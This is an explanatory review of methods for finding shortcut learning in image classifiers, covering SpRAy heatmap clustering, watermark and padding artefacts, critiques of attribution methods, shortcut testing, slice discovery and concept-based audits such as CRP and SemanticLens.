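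ViRelAy's user guide, *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, goes through the horse case. The k-means clusters are not very informative, so the user looks at the t-SNE map for small islands of points away from the main group. The user then selects an island and looks at its pictures. Each has a copyright notice at the bottom, though this may not be obvious at first. Laying the heatmaps over the pictures shows that the notices are bright and the horses are not. This is quicker than reading every heatmap, but it depends on a person spotting the island and then the copyright notice.

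A model that used the same shortcut on every picture of a class would produce a single uniform group, with no islands. The horse classifier came close to this with boats, which it recognised by the water in almost every picture. The guide therefore goes too far when it suggests that the classifier has learned a robust strategy for birds because their map, unlike the one for horses, has no islands. An auditor has to examine the main group as carefully as the islands.

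### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They audited a Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier is an older type of model that summarises small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a simple classifier. The neural network was pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

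For pictures of horses, the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in upright pictures
- detecting a source tag in wide pictures
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition

The tag appears in two clusters, probably because resizing landscape and portrait images to the same square grid puts it in different places, so a cluster is not always a separate strategy. For both the neural network's heatmaps and the photographs themselves, the largest jump in eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single group in each case.

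About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and they all came from one online collection. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The bright area in the corner of its heatmap vanished and the rest stayed the same. The neural network's output hardly changed. Like the Ferrari test, this shows directly that the tag changes the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

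The hurdles show what heatmaps can add to a comparison of scores. Both models did better on horse pictures with hurdles than on those without, which might suggest that both relied on the hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted them. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network probably did better because of this pose.

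The researchers had already found the tag in the horse photographs by looking at individual heatmaps, so the horse case does not show that SpRAy can discover a shortcut. The aeroplane case is better evidence. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its edge pixels. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy separated a small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps in which the strips were bright. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the pattern.

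They checked the finding by filling the added area in other ways. On pictures of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the network's average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less than plain random colours. On pictures without an aeroplane, a plain border of a suitable colour raised the score. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, where the added strips are at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, where they are at the sides. The network had apparently learned that a smooth area above and below an object suggests an aeroplane.

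This shortcut was weaker than the horse tag, since the network recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves. But it would have been hard to find by other means. The strips are not in the original photographs, so studying the dataset would not have revealed them. A test on new photographs might also have missed them, because the same preparation would have added the same strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network could raise many false alarms if connected to a camera pointed at the sky. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) reports another shortcut created by data preparation, in this case removing the skull from brain scans, and uses SpRAy to explore how the classifiers behave.

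The eigengap did not reveal everything, even in this small collection. The Fisher vector classifier also used a featureless background in the upper part of the picture as a shortcut for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed this on the t-SNE map, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues. They also applied SpRAy to an agent that plays Atari Pinball, and the clusters matched phases of play.

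### Why a shortcut is harder to find than a backdoor

Computing and clustering heatmaps would be unnecessary if the images that trigger a shortcut already stood out inside the model. Earlier research had shown that images with backdoor triggers do. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small patch, to training images of various classes and relabelling them all as one class. The trained model then predicts that class whenever an image contains the trigger.

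Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested whether the same detector also finds shortcuts. They took CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and made two altered versions using the same 3-by-3-pixel grey patch. For the backdoor, they added the patch to 10% of all training images and changed their labels to "airplane". For the shortcut, they added it to 25% of the airplane images and left the labels alone. They planted both features, but the shortcut imitates a confounder that occurs naturally in a single class.

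They trained a small network on each version and recorded its activations, the values its internal units take for each image. The detector finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and gives high scores to images far out along it. Its AUC for picking out the images with the patch was 1.0 for the backdoor, but for the shortcut it was barely above 0.5, little better than guessing.

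Anders and colleagues attribute the difference to the rest of the image. When a frog with the patch is labeled "airplane", the patch is the only evidence of an airplane and has to outweigh everything that suggests a frog, which produces unusual activations. On an actual airplane, the patch only adds to evidence that was already sufficient, so the activations stay close to those of other airplanes.

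The explanation is plausible, but the second network may also have mostly ignored the patch, which would have left little for any detector to find. Anders and colleagues do not report checking whether the network relied on it. They also did not run SpRAy on these images, so the experiment shows a weakness of one alternative to clustering attributions but does not show that clustering would have done better.

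### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is manageable for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC but not for the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore devised a score, τ (tau), that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into separate clusters, so an auditor can start with the highest-ranked classes.

To compute τ, the program describes each heatmap by its values in the eigenvectors, the lists of numbers that belong to the eigenvalues. It then clusters the heatmaps of a class in several ways, for instance into two groups, three groups and so on. For each clustering C it computes a separability R(C), which is high when the centres of the clusters are far apart and the heatmaps within each cluster are close together. This measure comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical method in statistics. The score is the average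 over all the clusterings:

τ = (1/m) Σ R(C)

Here m is the number of clusterings. In the example with six heatmaps, A, B and C share the same values in the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are zero, and D, E and F share another set. The spread within each group is therefore zero, which makes the two groups as easy to separate as possible.

Anders and colleagues first tried τ on handwritten digits, where they could plant a shortcut and know the right answer. They made ten datasets, one for each digit, in which they coloured 20% of that digit's images and left all other images white. They then trained a model on each dataset. To test whether a model relied on colour, they coloured every test image. All the models were 98% to 99% accurate on white digits.

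The score τ was high for six of the ten digits. For five of those (0, 3, 6, 7 and 9), accuracy on the coloured test set fell below 30%, and the models often mistook other coloured digits for the one whose images had been coloured in training. τ was also high for the digit 1, although colour caused comparatively few errors in that model. The model for the digit 8 had a fairly strong tendency to classify coloured digits as 8s, but the clustering missed this and τ was close to zero.

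This test was favourable because the researchers knew that each class contained two kinds of image and told the program to look for two clusters. They also kept the colour channels of the heatmaps separate. People often add the channels up for display, but an auditor who did so could lose the information that exposes a shortcut based on colour.

For the ImageNet test, Anders and colleagues used VGG-16, a widely used network trained by other researchers. They examined by hand the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, and noted which appeared to contain a shortcut. Among the top 20, a higher τ was a strong indicator of a suspected shortcut. In the other two sets, τ predicted suspected shortcuts about as well as chance. These shortcuts were only sporadic, but even a class in the lowest 2% could contain one. Anders and colleagues conclude that a high score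 is an excellent indicator of a shortcut but that a low score does not rule one out.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion has a weakness, because the researchers decided which classes contained a shortcut from their own understanding of the images and of what each label should cover. They recorded candidate shortcuts but did not test in each case whether the network relied on the feature. The comparison therefore shows that τ agrees with the judgment of people looking for shortcuts. A feature they could not recognise as a shortcut would not have counted as one, whatever its score.

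The clusters were often easy to understand. The class "laptop" ranked very high because many of its pictures showed the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle, with different designs on the lid. Some garbage trucks had a watermark in the lower left corner. Many pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, showed them on mannequins, whose heads were bright in the heatmaps. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the lower right. The Latin-letter watermark also appeared in other classes.

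### Shortcuts that appear deeper in the network

A watermark always looks much the same, but a shortcut such as "a person's bare chest" can appear anywhere and at any size, so heatmaps of such pictures may have little in common cell by cell. Anders and colleagues therefore also clustered the relevance scores of units inside the network, which LRP computes as it works back from the output to the pixels. Units in later layers tend to respond to the same thing wherever it appears.

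The best layer depended on the shortcut. The classes "laptop", where the suspicious feature was the repeated lid, and "mountain bike", where it was a grey border with a watermark, separated most clearly at the input. "Swimming trunks" separated most clearly at the fourth layer of the network's feature extractor, so an auditor who looked only at input heatmaps could have overlooked it.

Anders and colleagues divided the swimming trunks into 32 clusters and ranked them by how much τ fell when they left each one out. The two most separable clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks that looked alike. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. An auditor who stopped after the first two clusters would have found nothing wrong. A cluster can be distinct for a good reason, and only a person who knows what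 the label should mean can tell whether it is. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point about clustering both heatmaps and internal scores.

### From a suspicious cluster to a confirmed shortcut

Finding a cluster also doesn't show that its common feature matters. Anders and colleagues tested some of their candidates by adding the feature to every image in a validation set of 100 ImageNet classes. If the network relies on the feature as a sign of one class, its accuracy on the other classes should fall.

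Accuracy collapsed for "jigsaw puzzle", whose pictures often have the outlines of puzzle pieces over them. It barely changed for "garbage truck", although the watermark had formed a well-separated cluster and was bright in the heatmaps. Anders and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. Perhaps the watermark only strengthens an answer the rest of the picture already supports, and cannot make the model classify a picture of something else as a garbage truck. Whatever the reason, a developer who treated every bright cluster as a serious flaw would spend effort on some that make little difference.

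When a shortcut does matter, the clusters help remove it, because they show which images contain the feature. One method is to add the feature to images of other classes and continue training, so that it no longer predicts any one class. When the puzzle-piece outlines were added to every image, this method brought accuracy back to about 50%. In the experiment with coloured digits, the retrained models did almost as well on fully coloured test sets as on ordinary ones.

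The other method needs no retraining of the network. A simple classifier learns to separate the activations of images with the feature from those of images without it, which gives a direction v, a vector of length 1. The method then replaces the activations x of every image with

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

Here I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of images without the feature. The first term removes the component of x along the direction v, and the second puts the average value in its place. The network's later layers then receive no information from this direction about whether the feature is present.

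Anders and colleagues used this method on ISIC 2019, a dataset of skin lesion photographs. Colourful band-aids appear beside some of the lesions, but only in the largest class, melanocytic nevi (benign moles). A network that takes a band-aid as a sign of a benign mole could misclassify a melanoma as benign. In the study by Winkler and colleagues, surgical ink caused the opposite error, false alarms on benign moles, which is usually less dangerous.

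The researchers trained a VGG-16 network that classified 82% of held-out images correctly. They then added the band-aid direction to the activations of images from every class. At the tenth layer, where this had the greatest effect, the average probability for the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while the probability for a benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. Applying the correction restored both to nearly their original values.

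The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction removes the same direction that Anders and colleagues had added. They acknowledge this problem in their ImageNet experiments. Heatmaps of unaltered photographs with band-aids are better evidence. After the correction at the tenth layer, the band-aids were less relevant to the network's answer and the moles more relevant. But they show this for only three photographs and do not report how many diagnoses improved.

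The skin-lesion experiment also does not show that clustering would have found the band-aids, since the researchers already knew about them. The same is partly true of their last example, a network that classifies faces as male or female and treated a shirt collar as a sign of a man. Earlier research had already used LRP to identify some of the biases in that dataset, and the researchers picked the pictures with and without collars by hand. The correction worked fairly well on pictures of men but was unreliable on pictures of women, because the direction v came only from pictures of men. In one case, the network treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

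## The case for testing on different data instead

To confirm shortcuts, Lapuschkin, Anders and their colleagues changed the pictures, for instance by adding the photographer's tag to a picture of a Ferrari, and measured the effect on the output. Sceptics think these tests supplied the real evidence and that developers should focus on them. They consider heatmaps unreliable because a heatmap can look normal when the model relies on a shortcut, or highlight a feature that the model ignores.

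### Heatmaps and the uninformed auditor

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on models with flaws they had planted. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In each training set, they added an artificial signal to the images of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other signals were vertical stripes and a blurred background, which people do not easily notice.

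To check that a model relied on its signal, Adebayo and colleagues took test images that the model had not assigned to the chosen class, added the signal, and measured how many switched to that class. They classified a model as reliant if more than 85% of the images switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This check edits the input in a controlled way, so they were already treating edits as the standard for judging explanations.

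The study tested three families of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation and training point ranking. The heatmaps came from four gradient-based methods, but not LRP. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". Training point ranking uses influence functions to list the training images that most affected a prediction.

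They scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the planted signal. A score of 1 means the two are identical, scores above 0.75 are high, and scores between 0.2 and 0.4 are weak. The ranges below cover the four heatmap methods.

| Images | Tag, reliant model | Tag, clean model | Blur, reliant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
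| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. With the plain gradient method on dog images, the clean model's heatmaps matched the ideal better than the reliant model's (0.76 against 0.71). An auditor who saw a bright tag there would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. The heatmaps hardly showed the blur, although an appendix table in the same paper gives much higher blur scores for hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, with no explanation for the difference.

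Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor who does not know the signal and happens to look only at images without it. They compared the heatmaps of reliant and clean models on such images and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert the auditor. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own standard, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But an auditor normally has only one model and would have to recognise its heatmaps as odd without a clean model's heatmaps for comparison.

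The other explanations also depended on knowing what to look for. Concept activation tests that targeted each signal by name revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. Tests that targeted only legitimate concepts, such as parts of the hand, gave statistically indistinguishable scores for reliant and clean models. Concept activation gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. Training point ranking helped only when the auditor started from an image that contained the signal.

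In a user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Among those without a warning, the median rating of the model that relied on a spurious signal was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the three explanations. The explanations may have made people slightly more cautious, but none led them to reject the model. Among those with a warning, only the users of concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2, while heatmap users gave it a 3.

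These participants judged individual explanations, and the paper assumes throughout that an analyst inspects heatmaps one at a time. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on single heatmaps, but it does not test an audit that groups thousands of them.

### Whether heatmaps reflect the model or the picture

Doubts of this kind go back at least to 2018, when Julius Adebayo and others published sanity checks for heatmap methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, destroying what it had learned. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* that many methods still produced identical attributions. Even a method that passes this check by responding to randomised weights could fail to distinguish a model with a shortcut from one without.

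Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made that harder comparison, using the kind of feature that had made LRP famous. They prepared three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and computed heatmaps with five methods, including two variants of LRP.

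The networks trained on the confounded version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same confound but 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heatmaps reflect what a model has learned, the watermark should have been much brighter in these networks' heatmaps than in those of the other networks.

When a test image had a watermark, the marked area received roughly twice the average importance, whichever collection the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on the confounded or the balanced collection explained only 2% to 3%. The importance was highest for networks trained without any watermarked images.

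Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect salience, meaning bright or high-contrast structures. They also reversed the colour coding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures carried the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Yet with two of the methods, one of them an LRP variant, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. In a second study, they made whole photographs of animals and vehicles lighter or darker. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

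Heatmaps that marked the watermark were partly right, even for networks trained without watermarks. Those networks had an AUC of 0.90 on plain images and 0.85 on the confounded test set, so the watermark did affect their output. Networks trained on the balanced collection may also have used the marked area, because a network that detects a watermark can subtract it from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a highlighted watermark that the model uses it as evidence of a dog.

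Clark and colleagues also discarded information that an auditor could have used by taking the absolute value of every score, which hides whether a feature counted for or against the answer. If a network has learned to associate watermarks with dogs, a watermark should count for "dog" and against "cat", so signed heatmaps might have separated the networks better. The researchers also tested only one type of network and left all the methods at their default settings.

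Tan and colleagues describe a related failure, which they call explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation works backwards from the model's output, highlighting whatever accompanies an answer instead of what led to it. To provoke this, they trained models on clean data and added a distractor only at test time. They trained one network to tell circles from squares, then put a bright pixel in the corner of every test picture of a square. They also trained a small language model to detect the words "apple" and "banana", then inserted "peach" into 95% of the test sentences that contained either word.

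They measured inversion with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

R measures how closely changes in the attributions follow changes in the model's output, and F measures how well the attributions match the effect of altering each feature. For the shape classifier, the bright pixel raised the score of all four methods tested. The score for SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, rose from 0.46 to 0.63. For the text model, the rise ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.10. A proposed repair, which reduces attributions that change when the input is slightly altered, shrank the rise by only 1.8 percentage points on average and increased it for some methods.

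This is weaker evidence than the watermark study. A good attribution should change when altering a feature changes the output, yet the formula counts that agreement as a fault. Tan and colleagues also assume that the models ignore the distractor because the models were never trained with it. The occlusion result casts doubt on this assumption. Occlusion would give a score of zero to a pixel that the network ignored, but its inversion score also rose, from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network may have been responding to the bright pixel.

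### Two replies

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. It applied the same three measures to artificial heatmaps. Heatmaps made of noise scored at least 0.965 on all three, and ideal heatmaps scored 0.99 or more. Measures that barely separate ideal heatmaps from noise cannot show much about real ones. But Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at nearly zero, so the scores may depend heavily on details such as how the heatmaps are scaled.

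Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a classifier learns to tell from a single heatmap whether the model that produced it relies on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it did as well even with images that lacked the signal and came from unaffected classes, where a person could see nothing unusual in the heatmap.

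Heatmaps can therefore contain more information about a shortcut than people notice. But the classifier was trained using models with the same signal it later had to detect, and a developer who could train such a classifier would already know which shortcut to look for. The result doesn't show how an auditor without that knowledge could extract the information.

The other reply is that a group of heatmaps can show what a single one cannot. An audit of the whole dataset has a clear advantage over the uninformed auditor in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, because if the data contain tagged images, the audit includes them. Grouping also makes a repeated pattern stand out from random variation. Whether it makes the pattern more trustworthy depends on the kind of error in the heatmaps. Suppose that heatmap i gives a region the score

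hᵢ = m + b + eᵢ

where m is the region's true contribution, b is an error that every heatmap in the group shares and eᵢ is random noise. Averaging n heatmaps divides the typical size of the noise by √n but leaves b unchanged. Say the model ignores a tag (m = 0), but the tag's brightness adds 0.5 to every score and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In one heatmap the false 0.5 is lost in the noise. In the average of 100, the noise has shrunk to 0.1 and the tag looks clearly important. Grouping has made a wrong conclusion more convincing.

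An error that was identical in all the heatmaps of a class would not produce separate clusters, but an error caused by a visible tag affects only the tagged images, so it could split them off into a cluster even when the model ignores the tag. Clark and colleagues did not run SpRAy, but they computed the dominant pattern across the heatmaps of all watermarked test images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern, even for networks that had never trained on watermarked images. The watermark's salience could also explain why Anders and colleagues found a distinct cluster of watermarked garbage trucks even though the watermark barely affected the network's accuracy.

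Salience cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Lapuschkin and colleagues audited two models on the same horse photographs, the tagged pictures formed separate clusters only for the model that relied on the tag. The tag was equally conspicuous in both cases, though the models were of very different types, which may account for some of the contrast. A cluster still only suggests what a model may be relying on, and checking that requires editing the images.

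### External validation and controlled edits

The sceptics' alternatives all examine the model's output. External validation needs labelled data from another source, but nobody has to guess the confounder. In the watermark study, a developer who tested each network only on data like its own training data would have chosen the flawed one, which scored 0.92 while the others scored about 0.90. The order reversed when the data changed. In the study of lightness, the AUC of the confounded networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

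External validation misses shortcuts that still work at the new site, as chest drains might. Accuracy can also fall for reasons other than a shortcut, and Clark and colleagues point out that one is a change in features genuinely related to the label.

A controlled edit identifies the cause by changing one feature and leaving the rest alone. The auditor must already suspect a specific feature, so the method cannot find one that nobody has thought of. The auditor also needs a realistic way to add or remove the feature, which is easy for ink or a tag but hard for a scanner's diffuse traces. Edits can raise false alarms too, because an unfamiliar object may disrupt a model that has learned nothing about it, as the watermark did with networks trained without watermarks.

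### Subgroup tests and shortcut testing

A subgroup test compares a model's error rates across groups of patients or images. It requires group labels and enough cases in each group. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) found that the error rates of chest X-ray models changed by about 11% to 22% with each decade of a patient's age. Such a difference does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the disease may look different in older people or their diagnoses in the training data may be less accurate.

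Their method, shortcut testing, is meant to separate these explanations. It varies how much information about age a network encodes and checks whether the network's fairness changes as a result. A shared part of the network turns the X-ray into internal features, which two outputs use to predict the disease and age. During training, the researchers multiply the age output's corrections to the shared part by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared part store more information about age, and a negative one makes it discard some. They trained 125 models per test, using 25 factors with five random starting points each.

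For each model, the researchers measured how accurately a simple predictor could read age from the internal features, and how much the error rates varied with age. If models whose features contain less information about age are consistently fairer, the unfairness comes at least partly from using age as a shortcut. For effusion, or fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness was −0.22, which is small but statistically significant. The correlation strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers removed patients from the training data so that the age gap between sick and healthy patients widened to 11 years. When they matched the ages, no significant correlation remained.

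Two further results show that knowing a model contains information about a patient's age or race does not establish whether it uses that information. In the data for a skin-disease model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Yet changing how much information about age it encoded had no significant effect on its fairness. X-ray models trained on the age-matched data and on the skewed data also encoded about the same amount of information about age, but error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age in the first group and by 47% in the second. In a test on enlarged hearts, however, Brown and colleagues did find a significant link between how strongly models encoded race and how unfair they were.

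Shortcut testing requires naming the attribute, labelling every patient with it and training many models. It detects whether a training set-up has a shortcut but does not measure how strong the shortcut is, and small subgroups can make the result misleading. It also defines a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance.

In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a toolkit of more than 20 detectors, including SpRAy. Most of the detectors look for traces of a labelled attribute in a model's internal features. The team tested 12 of them on artificial data, and three raised an alarm every time, even when the data contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms, but would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected.

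### Slice discovery

Slice discovery is the alternative most similar to an attribution audit, because neither requires anyone to name the problem in advance. It groups a model's errors instead of its heatmaps. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent group of inputs on which the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, exceeds the overall average by a set margin. The search needs labelled data that the model did not train on, because models often fit their training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group. The radiologist who noticed that a model kept missing collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains was finding an error slice by hand.

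Programs that search for groups of errors have mixed success. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several on data with known error groups, such as landbirds photographed over water. For each known group, it took the program's best-matching set of images and counted how many of the ten most typical images in that set belonged to the group. For an ordinary network on the bird photographs, the share was 53% for the best program, Domino, and 5% for Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of high loss.

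Their own method reached 78% to 83%, but it works only with networks that first predict named concepts, such as wing colour, and then use those to predict the class. Someone must therefore annotate the training images with every concept that might matter. The method also showed that errors can have more than one cause. About 80% of the landbirds over water were classified correctly, and in one slice the errors came from the network misclassifying the birds as medium-sized, which in this dataset nearly always meant a waterbird.

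A person still has to work out what the images in a slice have in common, as with a cluster of heatmaps. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people a total of 40 slices from two programs, asked them to describe where an object detector failed, and checked the descriptions against new images. People were right more often with these slices than with a random sample of errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a slice was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same slice differently. An attribution auditor who trusts a cluster because its heatmaps look alike could be misled in the same way, although Johnson and colleagues did not test heatmaps. Even when the descriptions are correct, an experiment in *HiBug2* (2025) suggests that distinct slices can share an underlying problem.

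Unlike an attribution audit, slice discovery also needs the shortcut to cause errors in the available data. On the mismatched COVID-19 collections, a model that classified each image by its source would make no errors, so slice discovery would have nothing to group. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool called AttributionScanner that combines the two approaches. It weights each image's internal features by their attribution scores, then clusters the weighted features to find slices linked to spurious correlations.

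## The case for auditing internal concepts and using comparison models

Anders and colleagues found that pictures of swimming trunks formed clearer clusters at a layer inside the network than at the pixels. Findings like this support a position between SpRAy's advocates and its sceptics, that auditing a whole dataset makes sense but pixel heatmaps are the wrong thing to cluster. Some researchers, including Lapuschkin and Samek from the original SpRAy team, would cluster the features a network has learned internally. A group at King's College London keeps the heatmaps but compares them with heatmaps from other models trained for this comparison.

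### Splitting a heatmap by internal feature

A heatmap shows where a network found evidence but not what it found there. If it highlights a woodpecker's head, the network may have used the colour of the red stripe, the shape of the eye or both. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) splits the heatmap into a separate map for each internal feature. The method treats each unit in a layer as a detector for a concept, a pattern such as "fur" or "red spot" that recurs across images.

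Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, adds a filter to LRP. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of a set of units C and discards the rest before passing relevance further down:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ∈C (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

In the earlier example with two hidden units, the output of 8 for "horse" split into 6 for unit A and 2 for unit B, and the three inputs received 4, 3 and 1. The inputs receive 4, 2 and 0 if C contains only A, and 0, 1 and 1 if it contains only B. The two maps add up to the ordinary heatmap. If A responds to lettering and B to manes, the analyst learns that lettering supplied three quarters of the score.

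The analyst still has to work out what A responds to. Analysts usually look at the images that activate a unit most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which the unit contributed most to the answer, because a unit can be active without supporting the answer. In one network, for example, several units responded to the buttons on a remote control, but one of them, which detects keyboard layouts, counted against the answer "remote control".

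They used CRP to trace a watermark in a picture of a safe to a few units of a network trained on ImageNet. Switching off the 20 most relevant units showed that the watermark contributed to the network's prediction but did not determine it. They then searched for other classes that relied on one of these units and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The unit also detected a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it would have damaged legitimate classifications.

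Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study to test whether these explanations help people judge a model. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another that did not rely on it. They then showed participants explanations of both models' decisions on images with the border and asked whether the border had influenced each prediction. This design addresses the problem Clark and colleagues raised, since the border was equally conspicuous in both cases.

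| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Participants using integrated gradients, another gradient-based heatmap method, did little better than chance but reported the highest confidence. Even with CRP, participants wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence. They also knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that CRP would help someone discover an unknown one.

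### Clustering the concepts behind each decision

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues extended this approach to a whole dataset in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023). Like Anders and colleagues, they described each training image of a class by a vector ν, which records how relevant each unit in a layer was to the model's answer.

They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class, which treats them as coming from several bell-shaped clouds:

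p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Sᵢ)

Cloud i has centre μᵢ, a spread and orientation given by the matrix Sᵢ, and a share λᵢ of the images. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way for the network to reach its answer. Subtracting a prototype from the vector of a new decision shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, the network relied more than usual on water and less on the colour red.

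For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had also found. An auditor who examined only unusual decisions would have missed it, as with the boat pictures in the SpRAy audit. A group of cartons with cats inside lay far from the prototype, and the network was using the cats as evidence of a carton. This group got its own prototype only when the researchers raised the number of prototypes, which the auditor has to choose. Rare strategies are also a problem, because estimates of a cloud's shape are unstable when there are few images.

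Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether relevance is a better basis for clustering than activation. They fitted eight prototypes to images from eight related animal classes and checked whether new images were closest to the right one. Using relevance scores from LRP, they matched 56% to 71% of the new images correctly, depending on the network, compared with 28% to 40% using each unit's maximum activation. Guessing would give 12.5%. However, the test separates classes that people have already labelled, which may be easier than separating two strategies within one class.

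One shortcut they found has no particular location in the image. A network mistook a blurry photograph from an unrelated collection for a Windsor tie, and the most relevant concept was blur. Many of the training pictures of ties had low resolution, and the network had learned to associate blur with the class. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, pixel heatmaps hardly showed a planted blur. A unit that responds to blur can have a high relevance score even if no region of the heatmap stands out.

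### Naming the units automatically

A network can have thousands of units, too many for a person to inspect one by one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to name them. For each unit, a program collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. It then passes the crops to a model such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give matching images and text similar vectors. The average of the crops' vectors represents the unit.

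The auditor writes two lists, one of concepts the network should use for a class and one of concepts it should not. For the class "ox", the first list might include "curved horns" and the second "palm tree". The program measures how similar each unit's vector is to each phrase, then subtracts the vector's similarity to an empty caption. A unit that matches a phrase on the second list and is relevant to the network's answers may indicate a shortcut. A person reviews units that match neither list, so the audit can still find something nobody anticipated.

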